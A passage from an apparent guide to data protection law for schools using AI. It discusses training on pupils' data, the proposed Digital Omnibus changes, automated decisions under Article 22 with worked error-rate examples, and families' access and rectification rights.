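Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, so its view of training affects schools across the EU. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents (assistants that act on a user's behalf) and similar tools would read, but have now committed not to. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion that doesn't comply with the GDPR, partly because people who write to a user may not know that an agent is reading their messages.

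The Data Protection Commission was less absolute about special-category data, saying that companies may not train AI on it unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use this data, and talks with companies continue.

The statement names no company and doesn't mention schools. It concerns email and direct messages, so it doesn't directly settle whether a supplier may train on conversations with a tutor. It would become relevant immediately if an update let system A read pupils' school email, because that would include messages from classmates, parents and teachers. The DPC's reminder that people can opt out is of limited use to a school, which should keep training off for everyone instead of leaving each child to find the setting.

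### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus proposal would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR, but the changes described below are not law. The AI Act amendment in force since July 2026 came from a separate proposal.

The Commission's November 2025 text contained a new Article 88c that would have allowed a controller to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The web analytics company SealMetrics quotes the exceptions, which would have applied where other laws required consent or where a person's interests prevailed, "in particular where the data subject is a child". Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* adds that developers would have had to show safeguards, including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

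A second change would have added an exception to Article 9 for AI. Developers would have had to take measures to avoid collecting special-category data, and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could have left the data in place as long as they kept it out of the system's answers and away from third parties.

In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI development but wanted stronger safeguards. According to SealMetrics, their concerns included web scraping, an effective right to object, and explicit protection for children's data.

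The Council then changed direction twice. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of 15 April dropped Article 88c. IAPP pointed out that dropping the article could be seen as preserving the existing position, although the headline suggested a ban on training. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that a new compromise had brought legitimate interests back by 21 May.

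Member states still disagreed in the autumn. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify using real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to special rules for one technology in the GDPR. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the Council agreed its position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against.

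The article is now called 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the article refers to legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), so the balancing test still applies. The article also provides for safeguards and the Article 21 right to object whatever the lawful basis. The exception for special-category data covers only data that remains incidentally, which the company must delete if it finds it. If deletion isn't technically possible, the company must prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

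| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI | Possible, case by case | Named in Article 88c | Named in Article 88bis |
| Children | Extra weight under Article 6(1)(f) | Article 88c repeats that wording | Article 6(1)(f) still applies |
| Right to object | Under Article 21; the controller can refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | Under Article 21 |
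| Leftover special-category data | Only under an existing exception | New exception, with a duty to remove | New exception for incidental leftovers, with a duty to delete |

### The case for the change, and the objections

Supporters want legal certainty. The think tank CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the legal basis for training has held back European AI development. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, told a conference in November that simplification "does not mean lowering standards" (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026). The Irish minister Thomas Byrne, speaking for the Council, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation, according to White.

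The Commission's clause on children gave their interests extra weight, which Article 6(1)(f) does anyway, but did not exclude them. The teachers' union federation ETUCE attacked a leaked draft in September, and in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) it wrongly described the clause as an exclusion that the Council had removed. ETUCE also said the Council had removed protections on minimisation, transparency and the right to object. The October text restored a right to object, though a weaker one than the Commission had proposed.

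ETUCE makes a better point about the balancing test. If the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, courts and authorities may assume from the start that it is valuable, which would tilt the balance against pupils. Nobody can know by how much until a court applies the article.

noyb, in *AI* (2026), goes further and says that the agreed text would make processing in the context of AI automatically lawful. That overstates it, since a reference to Article 6(1)(f) brings in the necessity and balancing tests. But noyb is right that Articles 21 and 24 would apply even if Article 88bis didn't mention them, so those references add no new protection. Its conclusion that the article requires no material safeguards also suggests that the Commission's wording on children didn't return.

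The change would matter less to state schools than either side implies, because they can't rely on legitimate interests for teaching. Article 88bis would strengthen the supplier's legal position but wouldn't give the school a basis for handing over the data. The exception for residual special-category data wouldn't fit system A well either, because a supplier that knows children confide in an AI tutor can hardly describe their health data as incidental. The Council's new Article 25a would let some recipients treat coded data as not personal, but processors would remain subject to the GDPR. The change would have more effect on private schools and on chatbots that children use at home.

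The children's rights network Eurochild and others asked Parliament to ban the use of children's data to train AI or to detect bias (*Joint Letter EP Digital Omnibus on AI February 2026*, 2026). A ban on training would be easier for a school to apply than a balancing test, but a ban on bias detection would prevent the example school from finding out whether system B wrongly flags disabled pupils more often than others.

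Parliament has no position yet. A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). By October the two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments. They disagree, and Stroebele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as refusing any compromise on data protection and the conservative Aura Salla as demanding real deregulation. Parliament aims to settle its position in February 2027, but Duball reports that Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of its members, expects a delay.

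### Contract wording and checks

The school should write its contracts for the law as it stands, and make sure that a later change doesn't loosen them. Standard terms often allow any use "permitted by applicable law", and such a clause could grow wider on the day the Omnibus takes effect. The example school could ask both suppliers to accept these terms:

1. The supplier uses pupils' data only to run the service, keep it secure and fix faults that the school reports.
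2. The supplier and its sub-processors do not use pupils' data, or anything derived from them, to train or fine-tune an AI model, except under clause 3. Replacing names with codes does not lift this ban.
3. The supplier adapts a model with pupils' data only on the school's separate written instruction, in a copy that serves no other customer. It deletes that copy when the contract ends.
4. A change in the law does not widen these permissions. Only an amendment signed by the school can do so.
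5. The supplier tells the school within five working days if an authority or court finds that anyone unlawfully trained a model used in the service. The school may then suspend the service or end the contract without charge.

For system A, the school should check that pupils' accounts fall under these terms, not the supplier's consumer terms. An administrator should be able to switch training off for everyone. The school should check feedback buttons separately, because a thumbs-down may send the whole conversation to the supplier's developers. It should also check whether the supplier's staff rate conversations, since those ratings can become training data. The provider of the underlying model must accept the same ban as the supplier.

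The school can't reliably test from outside whether the supplier keeps its promise not to train on pupils' data. It could type an odd invented sentence into a test account and later ask the supplier's newest model to complete it, but a model trained on a sentence only once usually won't reproduce it. Audit rights and a shared evaluation by the education authority are more useful.

For system B, the school should ask whose records were used to train the model, in which country and on what lawful basis, and whether those records included health data or support notes. Removing support records from the school's own export doesn't show what the training records contained. The school should also ask whether the model stores individual records.

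The supplier of system B will probably want to know which pupils left early, because it needs those outcomes to train the next version. The school can decline and report only totals each year, for example that 9 of the 50 pupils with high scores left early, as did 6 of the other 950. If the supplier can't explain where its training records came from, the school shouldn't use the model to score anyone.

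## Making decisions about pupils with automated scores and grades

The example school still has to decide what its staff may do with the early-leaving scores from system B, even if the supplier can account for the system's training records and a national law clearly allows the scoring. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts serious decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. It applies to automated grades and admissions as well as risk scores.

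### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

A school can breach Article 22 even if no pupil or family objects. Although the article is worded as a "right", the national authorities treated it as a general prohibition in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). The Court of Justice did the same in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21).

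The prohibition applies only if all three of these conditions hold:

- There is a decision. The Court reads this term broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- The decision is solely automated, so nobody has any real influence on the outcome. A teacher who clicks "confirm" on every result doesn't change that.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a pupil a school place affects the pupil's legal position. For other effects, the 2018 guidelines ask whether the decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. They give university admission as an example.

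Profiling that doesn't lead to such a decision falls outside Article 22, though the rest of the GDPR still applies to it.

### The exceptions and their safeguards

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract between the controller and the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

A school can rarely rely on contract or consent to justify a solely automated decision, for the same reasons as under Article 6. Consent also requires a fair alternative for pupils who refuse, and a school that can offer those pupils a human decision could offer one to every pupil.

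The remaining option is a national law that authorises the automated decision itself and lays down safeguards. A general power to process pupils' data isn't enough. Such a law can be narrow. Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, for example, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or judgement to exercise. Marking an essay would fail that test, although the German states, which run the schools, have their own procedure acts.

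An automated decision that falls under an exception to Article 22 still needs a lawful basis under Article 6. In *SCHUFA* the Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must also respect Articles 5 and 6.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71, as reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, also calls for measures against discriminatory effects, such as those based on ethnic origin or health. The right to contest a decision is of little use to a pupil unless someone can change the result in time. If a school wrongly refuses a pupil a place and corrects the mistake in November, the pupil has already started the year elsewhere.

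Article 22(4) sets stricter limits for special-category data. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a) or for a substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g), and only with suitable safeguards. The health care exception isn't enough, so a school psychologist who lawfully runs a dyslexia screening tool under it can't let the tool alone grant or refuse extra time in exams.

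### Recital 71 and children

Recital 71 says that solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects "should not concern a child". Article 22 doesn't repeat this, so the 2018 guidelines don't treat it as an absolute ban. They recommend that controllers generally not rely on Article 22's three exceptions to justify such decisions about children, but they accept that an automated decision may sometimes be necessary, for instance to protect a child's welfare.

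A stricter reading, which would ban such decisions about children outright, has some support. The Court used recital 71 to interpret Article 22 in *SCHUFA*, and lawmakers presumably included the recital's sentence about children for a reason. But an outright ban would rule out an automatic emergency referral at night, when no member of staff is there to make it.

In the United Kingdom, the ICO's *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions* also advises paying careful attention to the recital but doesn't treat it as a prohibition. That guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with looser rules, so a school in the EU can't use current UK practice as a model.

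The example school should have a person make every serious decision about a pupil under 18. In theory it has a little more freedom with its 18-year-olds, but a separate procedure for a few final-year pupils would create more work than it saved.

### From admissions to practice exercises

The same software can fall inside or outside Article 22, depending on what the school does with its output.

| Use | Is the effect serious enough? | When Article 22 applies |
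|---|---|---|
| Admission | Yes | Software ranks the applicants and the school sends offers straight from the list |
| Final exam grades | Yes, because qualifications and university places depend on them | Software sets the grade and no examiner looks at the answers |
| Streaming by ability | Usually, if the placement lasts or closes off later courses | A test result places the pupil automatically |
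| Plagiarism flags | Not the flag alone, but a zero or a disciplinary record usually is | The mark drops automatically, or staff treat the flag as proof |
| Practice exercises | Normally not | The software keeps a pupil on an easier programme for months |

France's national platform, Admission Post-Bac, allocated places in higher education. When a course that wasn't allowed to select its students had too many applicants, an algorithm ranked them by home district, order of preference and family situation, and drew lots to break ties. In 2017, shortly before the GDPR applied, the CNIL gave the ministry formal notice to stop deciding solely by algorithm, under a French prohibition similar to the GDPR's, and to explain the system better to applicants. The ministry replaced the platform the following year.

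Multiple-choice exams, which machines have marked for decades, meet all three conditions on a literal reading if the result decides whether a pupil passes. Arguably, the examiners made the real decision when they wrote the answer key and set the pass mark, but the French ministry could have said much the same about its ranking rules. An exam body can reduce the risk by having an examiner approve the results and recheck any paper on request.

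Teachers can check some plagiarism flags more easily than others. A text-matching program usually shows the matching passages, so the teacher can compare them. A detector of AI-written text may give only a percentage, with no passages to compare. The teacher then needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the pupil about the essay.

Practice exercises are the easiest case. System A, the chatbot tutor, can choose the next fractions problem by itself, because a bad choice wastes only a few minutes of the pupil's time. If its marks count towards the term grade, a teacher has to look at the pupil's answers and be free to give a different mark.

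### *SCHUFA*: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to pay what they owe and supplies the scores to banks and other companies. A woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, so she asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA. Hesse's data protection authority declined to take further action against SCHUFA, so she took the authority to court.

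The German court reported that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in people's protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

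Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The ruling doesn't outlaw scores. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes scoring as "permitted only under certain conditions". The Court left the German court to decide whether a national provision could authorise SCHUFA's scores, but expressed serious doubts about that provision.

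### A form tutor who follows a score

Whether *SCHUFA* applies to system B depends partly on who runs it. If the education authority calculates the scores and sends them to schools, the situation is much like that of the credit agency and the bank, because the school acts on a score that only the authority can explain. If the school runs system B itself, with the supplier as its processor, one controller is responsible for both the score and what follows. The gap in protection that concerned the Court then doesn't arise, and a data protection authority would ask whether the school's whole procedure involves meaningful human judgement.

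The case for applying Article 22 is that a tutor may have even less reason than a bank to resist a score. A bank loses money if it turns away good customers, whereas a tutor who wrongly ignores a high score may have to explain that to the head. A school can also "draw strongly" on scores without following them blindly. For example, if it gives its 60 mentoring places to the pupils with the 60 highest scores, the pupil in 61st place misses out because of their score, even if a tutor signed the list.

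On the other hand, the ruling concerned loans that banks refused almost automatically. A form tutor knows the pupil, and a score may lead only to a friendly conversation, which is much less serious than being refused a loan. If every influential score counted as a decision, Article 22 would cover a large part of ordinary profiling, and teachers might go back to relying on hunches that nobody can check.

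Article 22 isn't limited to contracts, so the argument about them is weak. The Court mentioned contracts because the German court had asked about them. The argument about effects is stronger. A score that prompts a tutor to look at a pupil's situation most likely falls outside Article 22. But the article probably applies when a score determines who gets a mentor, moves to an easier programme or appears before a disciplinary panel, unless someone makes a genuine judgement before the decision is made.

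### What explanation the school owes

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people who make an access request to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. She wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached its result.

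The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough.

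For system B, such an explanation might read: "The system flagged you because you had 14 unexcused days this term and your average fell from 3.8 to 3.1 out of 5. With six unexcused days it would not have flagged you." A 13-year-old can follow this and may spot a mistake, for example if eight of the 14 days were a hospital stay that nobody recorded.

Many different changes could have kept the pupil below the threshold, and the supplier's software may pick one that makes the model look good. This kind of explanation also covers only the score. Coming to school on eight more days would have lowered the score, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the pupil less likely to leave.

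Suppliers often refuse to explain a model because it contains trade secrets. Under the ruling, a controller that makes this argument has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

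The school therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to provide a usable explanation of each score and to cooperate if an authority asks for more. If a tutor makes the real decision, Article 22 may not apply, and the pupil may have no strict right to this explanation. The school should still give it, because a tutor who can't explain a score to a pupil can't review it properly.

### Real review and rubber-stamping

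Under the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's 2018 guidelines, a controller can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person who reviews a decision should have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record in its impact assessment how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software reported signs of fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. A school could face the same difficulty if its only evidence of review is a tutor's name next to each score.

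Tutors need time, the records behind the score and a rough idea of how often the system is wrong. They also need to be able to disagree with the score without the head's permission. People tend to go along with a computer's suggestion (researchers call this automation bias), so each tutor should note which pupils they are worried about before opening the scores. This takes a few minutes for a form group of 25.

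Signs that a school is rubber-stamping scores include:

- tutors accept nearly every flag, although the system is often wrong;
- they spend seconds on each pupil, or confirm a whole list with one click;
- they see the score but not the marks and absences behind it;
- they have to justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it;
- the letter to the family goes out before the review;
- nobody can name a pupil for whom the review changed anything.

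The school has to compare how often reviewers agree with the system against the system's known errors. High agreement alone doesn't prove that the review is a sham, since reviewers would be right to agree with a very reliable system most of the time.

### The grades of summer 2020

When Covid-19 prevented exams from taking place, two large exam systems calculated grades instead. The GDPR still applied in the United Kingdom at the time, because the Brexit transition period ran until the end of 2020.

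In England, the exams regulator Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have achieved at A-level, the main school-leaving exam, and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Its model then calculated a spread of grades for each school and subject from the school's recent results, adjusted for how well the new pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned those grades in order of rank. It didn't use the teachers' grades for groups of more than 15 pupils. It relied on them for groups of five or fewer, and combined them with the calculated grades for groups in between.

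If the model predicts two As, six Bs, eight Cs, three Ds and one fail for a class of 20, the pupil ranked last fails, even if the teacher expected a C and this year's class has no weak pupils. This did not happen in small classes, which were more common in private schools.

About 39% of the A-level grades issued in England on 13 August 2020 were lower than the teachers' grades. After protests and threats of legal action, Ofqual agreed on 17 August to give pupils the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

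Ofqual said its model didn't make automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part. No court ruled on this before the grades were withdrawn. The ranking was a human judgement, and it mattered a great deal. But in a large class the teacher had no say in how many pupils would fail, and nobody had to check whether the final grade was right for the individual pupil. Under the test in the 2018 guidelines, human input at the start of the process is a poor substitute for someone who can correct the result.

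The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school-leaving diploma in many countries, also cancelled its exams that spring. It calculated grades from pupils' coursework, their teachers' predictions and data on each school's past results. In August 2020, Norway's data protection authority notified the IB that it intended to order corrections to the grades. The authority considered them unfair and inaccurate because they were based partly on the results of earlier pupils. Later that month the IB revised its method, which raised some grades and lowered none.

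The Norwegian notice was only provisional, but its reasoning is still useful to schools because the Article 5 principles of fairness and accuracy apply whether or not people take part in a decision. If a score mostly reflected what had happened to other children, a form tutor's signature would not make it fair or accurate.

### System B's errors

We assume that 80 of the example school's 1,000 pupils would leave early if nobody stepped in. In the supplier's tests, the model has a sensitivity of 75%, meaning it flags 75% of the pupils who would leave. Its specificity is 85%, meaning it leaves 85% of the other pupils unflagged.

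Of the 80 future early leavers, the model flags 0.75 × 80 = 60 and misses 20. Of the other 920 pupils, it wrongly flags 0.15 × 920 = 138.

| | Would leave early | Would stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 138 | 198 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 782 | 802 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 198 flags (about 30%) are right. The model does better than random selection, since a random group of 198 pupils would contain only about 16 future early leavers. But a tutor who opens a flagged pupil's record should still expect that the flag is probably wrong.

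A supplier might prefer to advertise the model's accuracy, which is the share of all pupils it classifies correctly. Here that is (60 + 782) / 1,000, or about 84%. But a program that predicted that no pupil would leave would be 92% accurate without identifying any of the pupils who do, so the school should ask for the four numbers in the middle of the table instead.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong flags but makes the model miss more early leavers. If a higher threshold gave a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, the model would flag 40 pupils correctly and 46 wrongly. Nearly half the flags would be right, but the model would miss 40 early leavers instead of 20. The lower threshold makes sense if a flag leads only to a conversation. If a flag could lead to anything that might embarrass or disadvantage a pupil, the school needs the higher threshold or a different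 method. The school should choose the threshold itself, not just accept the supplier's default.

With 138 wrong flags, no flag should automatically trigger action, such as a letter to parents, a warning on the pupil's file or a change to the pupil's courses. The form tutor should first check that the marks and absences are correct, then consider circumstances the model has no data on, such as a recent move or a sick parent, and talk to the pupil if there still seems to be reason for concern. If the tutor then proposes something serious, such as a move to another programme, a second member of staff should review the case without treating the score as evidence.

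Meaningful review takes time. If the 1,000 pupils are in 40 form groups, each tutor has about five flags to review. At 20 minutes per flag, the school needs about 67 hours of staff time every time it runs the model. If it sets aside only one hour in total, each flagged pupil gets 18 seconds, which would be hard to call meaningful.

The school can also use these figures to test for rubber-stamping. If tutors confirm 190 of the 198 flags, at least 130 of those confirmations are wrong. Tutors can't predict exactly who will leave, so they can't be expected to remove all 138 wrong flags and keep the 60 correct ones. But if they confirm nearly every flag when 70% are wrong, they are not reviewing them.

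The 20 pupils whom the model misses are easier to overlook, because nobody receives a list of them. A tutor who was worried about a pupil might be reassured when the model doesn't flag them. The school should offer help on a tutor's recommendation alone, let pupils ask for it themselves, and never require a high score for a mentoring place. Form tutors should also review their unflagged pupils once a term.

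### The proposed rewording of Article 22

The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would also change Article 22. It would replace the right not to be subject to such automated decisions with a statement that they are allowed only in the three listed cases. The contract exception would apply even if a human could make the decision instead.

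The accompanying recital 38 in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) presents this as providing legal certainty. Companies have a fair point that the contract exception would hardly ever apply if "necessary" meant that only a machine could make the decision, since a human can almost always make it somehow. Under the recital, controllers should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but this doesn't require them to consider having a human decide.

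The Council first dropped the change from its February 2026 text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the deletion because the rewording would have made it easier to justify automated decisions in contracts. The change came back in April in a milder form. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note to the new draft, the compromise kept the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the rights-based wording. The clarification about contracts moved to the recital. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that, by late May, recital 38 also restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions.

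White's report on the Council's October position doesn't mention Article 22, so anyone who wants to rely on the spring wording should check it against the official text. Until Parliament and the Council adopt a common text, the current Article 22 applies.

Even the Commission's version would do little for a state school, which has no contract with its pupils. It would matter more to an adult on a private online course. The provider could argue that automated marking is necessary for the contract even though its teachers could mark the work, and the student would have to rely on the safeguards in Article 22(3) to have a person review a failed exam.

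## Informing families, answering their requests and handling complaints

A pupil can't ask a teacher to reconsider an early-leaving score without knowing it exists. The GDPR therefore requires the school to explain its use of data before anyone asks, and to answer families who want to know more.

### What the school has to tell pupils and parents

Article 12 requires information about data to be concise, easy to find and in language that a child can understand. Article 13 requires the school to inform pupils at the moment it collects data from them, including by observing them. If the data comes from another source, such as a pupil's previous school, Article 14 usually allows up to a month to inform them. Because system B, the early-leaving score, reuses existing records, Article 13(3) requires the school to announce the scoring before it calculates the first score.

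The Dutch data protection authority fined TikTok €750,000 in 2021 because the app gave young Dutch users a privacy statement in English. A notice full of legal terms is similarly hard for an 11-year-old to understand. The EDPB recommends visual elements for children, and a drawing of who can see which information would suit system A, the chatbot tutor.

For a 12-year-old, the school could write:

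> The tutor is a computer program. It can help you practise, but it isn't a person and it sometimes gets things wrong. We save your chats so that you can carry on where you stopped. We delete them 30 days after your last message, and we delete our backup copies up to 60 days after that. You can delete a chat sooner. Your teacher sees the answers you hand in, but not the rest of the chat. If there is a serious reason, such as a threat to someone, Ms Novak may read the part that matters, and she has to write down why. The company that runs the tutor sees a code, not your name. It isn't allowed to use your chats for adverts or to train AI. Please don't type private things, such as an illness or trouble at home. You can talk to Mr Haas, the school counsellor, about those. You can ask what we have saved about you, and ask us to correct or delete it. If the tutor is a problem for you because of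 something in your own life, tell us and we will look for another way. You won't get into trouble for asking. Ms Novak can help, and you can also complain to the data protection authority.

The school can test the notice by asking a few pupils, "Who can read your chats?" If they answer "nobody", the third paragraph needs rewriting.

The parents' version adds the details that a lawyer or a worried parent would look for. Following the Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Toolkit for Schools* (2024), written for Irish schools, it would give:

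- contact details for the school and its data protection officer;
- the lawful basis, with the section of the education act;
- the companies that receive data, and the safeguards for any transfer outside the European Economic Area;
- how long the school keeps each type of data, and why;
- whether the school profiles pupils or automates decisions, and with what effect;
- how to use each right and how to complain.

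It should also say that pupils have to use the tutor in lessons. It should present the right to object separately from all other information, as Article 21(4) requires. Pupils must be able to read this version too, because the data are theirs.

System B needs its own notice. It could begin: "Each term, a computer program uses your marks and unexcused absences to guess who might leave school early. It is wrong about most of the pupils it picks out, so your form tutor always checks first."

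### Who exercises a child's rights

Children have the same data protection rights as adults, but national law, rather than the GDPR, determines when a parent may exercise those rights for them.

Ireland sets no age at which children can exercise their own data protection rights. Under the DPC's toolkit, they can do so if they understand what they are asking for and it is in their best interests. A legal guardian can act for a child if this is in the child's best interests. Irish law presumes that it is unless there is evidence to the contrary, so most parents' requests are straightforward. As pupils get older, the school should give their own views more weight. From 17, it should deal directly with the pupil except in exceptional circumstances.

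The Data Protection Commission's *My child's data protection rights* (2023) says that an organisation may refuse a parent's request if the child or the other parent objects, or if the request is really about a quarrel between separated parents. It suggests that parents ask themselves, "If I were my child, would I want this?"

The Netherlands uses fixed ages. Its original GDPR bill, on the government's publication site, Officiële Bekendmakingen, had legal representatives exercise the rights of everyone under 16. The memorandum to a later bill, on the same site, proposed that representatives act for children under 12 and that children from 12 to 16 may also act for themselves. The resulting act, the *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (Staatsblad, 2026), is dated 10 June 2026. Dutch schools should check the act's final wording and start date.

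A school secretary can apply the Dutch approach by looking up a date of birth, whereas the Irish one requires judgement and probably a conversation with the pupil. Even with fixed ages, the school still has to decide what to do if a 14-year-old and her father both hold the right of access and she doesn't want him to use it.

A parent has no right under the GDPR to obtain the data of a child who has turned 18, unless the child authorises it. Education law may give parents separate rights. In Ireland, for instance, parents can see records of their child's educational progress until the child is 18, so a school that refuses a parent's data protection request may still have to provide the school report.

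### When a parent asks for counselling notes or private chats

The Data Protection Commission's *Children, Parents and Data Protection* (2022) discusses a father who wants notes from his child's counselling. He has no automatic right to them. Whoever holds the notes must consider the child's best interests, privacy and right to be heard, and whether the child spoke in confidence.

The same reasoning applies to system A's logs. Suppose a father asks for all his 14-year-old daughter's conversations with the tutor. Some are about fractions, but in one she writes that she is afraid to tell him she wants to change schools. The school has told pupils that even their teachers can't read these conversations, so she has good reason to expect privacy. The school should ask her before releasing anything. If she objects and national law allows it, the school can normally give the father her submitted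 answers but withhold the conversations.

Refusing a parent's request with "we hold messages that you may not see" could start an argument at home. A standard reply to every parent of a pupil that age reveals less: "We don't release pupils' conversations with the tutor without their agreement."

If a conversation suggests that the girl is in danger, child protection rules take precedence. They may require the school to tell her parents, or to keep the information from her parents if the danger comes from them.

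### Access to inputs, scores and logs

Article 15 entitles pupils to a copy of their data and to information about how the school uses that data. For system A, the copy includes conversations, submitted answers and the list of completed exercises. For system B, it includes the fields used to calculate the score, the score itself and anything the form tutor wrote about it. If Article 22 applies, the school must also explain how the system reached its result.

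Pupils don't have to say why they want the data. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a dentist's patient was entitled to a free first copy of his medical records, even though he wanted to use them in a claim against the dentist. A school therefore can't refuse a pupil's request because the family might use the score in a dispute. It may still ask about a parent's motives where national law makes the parent's authority depend on the child's best interests.

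Families may also ask who has looked at a score. In *Pankki S* (2023), an employee of a Finnish bank who was also its customer learned that colleagues had consulted his account data. The Court held that he could find out when and why they had done so, but normally not their names if they had acted on the bank's instructions. System B therefore needs an access log that records the date and purpose of each access. An entry such as "3 December, preparation for tutor meeting" would answer most families' questions.

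The school has to search beyond the two systems. The DPC's toolkit points out that personal data may also be in emails, in notebooks and on teachers' own phones. The school must also be able to get data back from the supplier, which the Austrian school in the Microsoft dispute could not do.

A copy shouldn't reveal private information about other people. If a pupil told the tutor about a classmate's eating disorder, the school should remove that passage before giving the conversation to the pupil's parents.

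### Correcting a fact and correcting an inference

Article 16 entitles people to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. This right is simple to apply to facts, such as a hospital stay that the school recorded as truancy. The DPC advises Irish schools that the right probably doesn't cover opinions or cases where someone merely disagrees with a record.

An AI's inference doesn't clearly belong to either group. The Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines on profiling extend the right to rectification to scores as well as inputs, which seems correct, since a wrong score can harm a pupil as much as a wrongly recorded absence. But how the right applies depends on the kind of inference. "Probably dyslexic" describes the pupil now, and a specialist can test it. If the specialist rules out dyslexia, the label is inaccurate and the school must correct or delete it. "30% likely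 to leave school early" is a prediction, and it isn't disproved if the pupil stays until the final exam.

If a prediction used wrong inputs, the school should correct them and recalculate the score. If the inputs were right and the family still disagrees, the school can attach the family's statement so that everyone who opens the score sees it. Under Article 18, the school generally can't use disputed data while it checks their accuracy.

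The right to rectification doesn't let pupils rewrite their schoolwork. The Court said in *Nowak* that an exam candidate can't use it to correct wrong answers afterwards, and the same should hold for a pupil's answers to a fractions exercise in the tutor's log.

### Objecting, deleting and taking data elsewhere

Pupils who object under Article 21 to a use of their data based on public task or legitimate interests must give reasons related to their own situation. The school can then continue only if it shows compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims. For example, a girl whose family has a protected address might object to system A because she fears a leak. The school would find it hard to show compelling grounds, because it could give her the same exercises on paper. It would be even harder for system B, because a form tutor can follow one pupil's progress without a score.

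Article 17 requires the school to delete data that it no longer needs, that it used unlawfully, or that a pupil has successfully objected to. The right has exceptions, including for data necessary for a legal obligation or a public task. A pupil can insist that the school delete tutor conversations after the 30 days, but can't have a final grade deleted just for being embarrassing.

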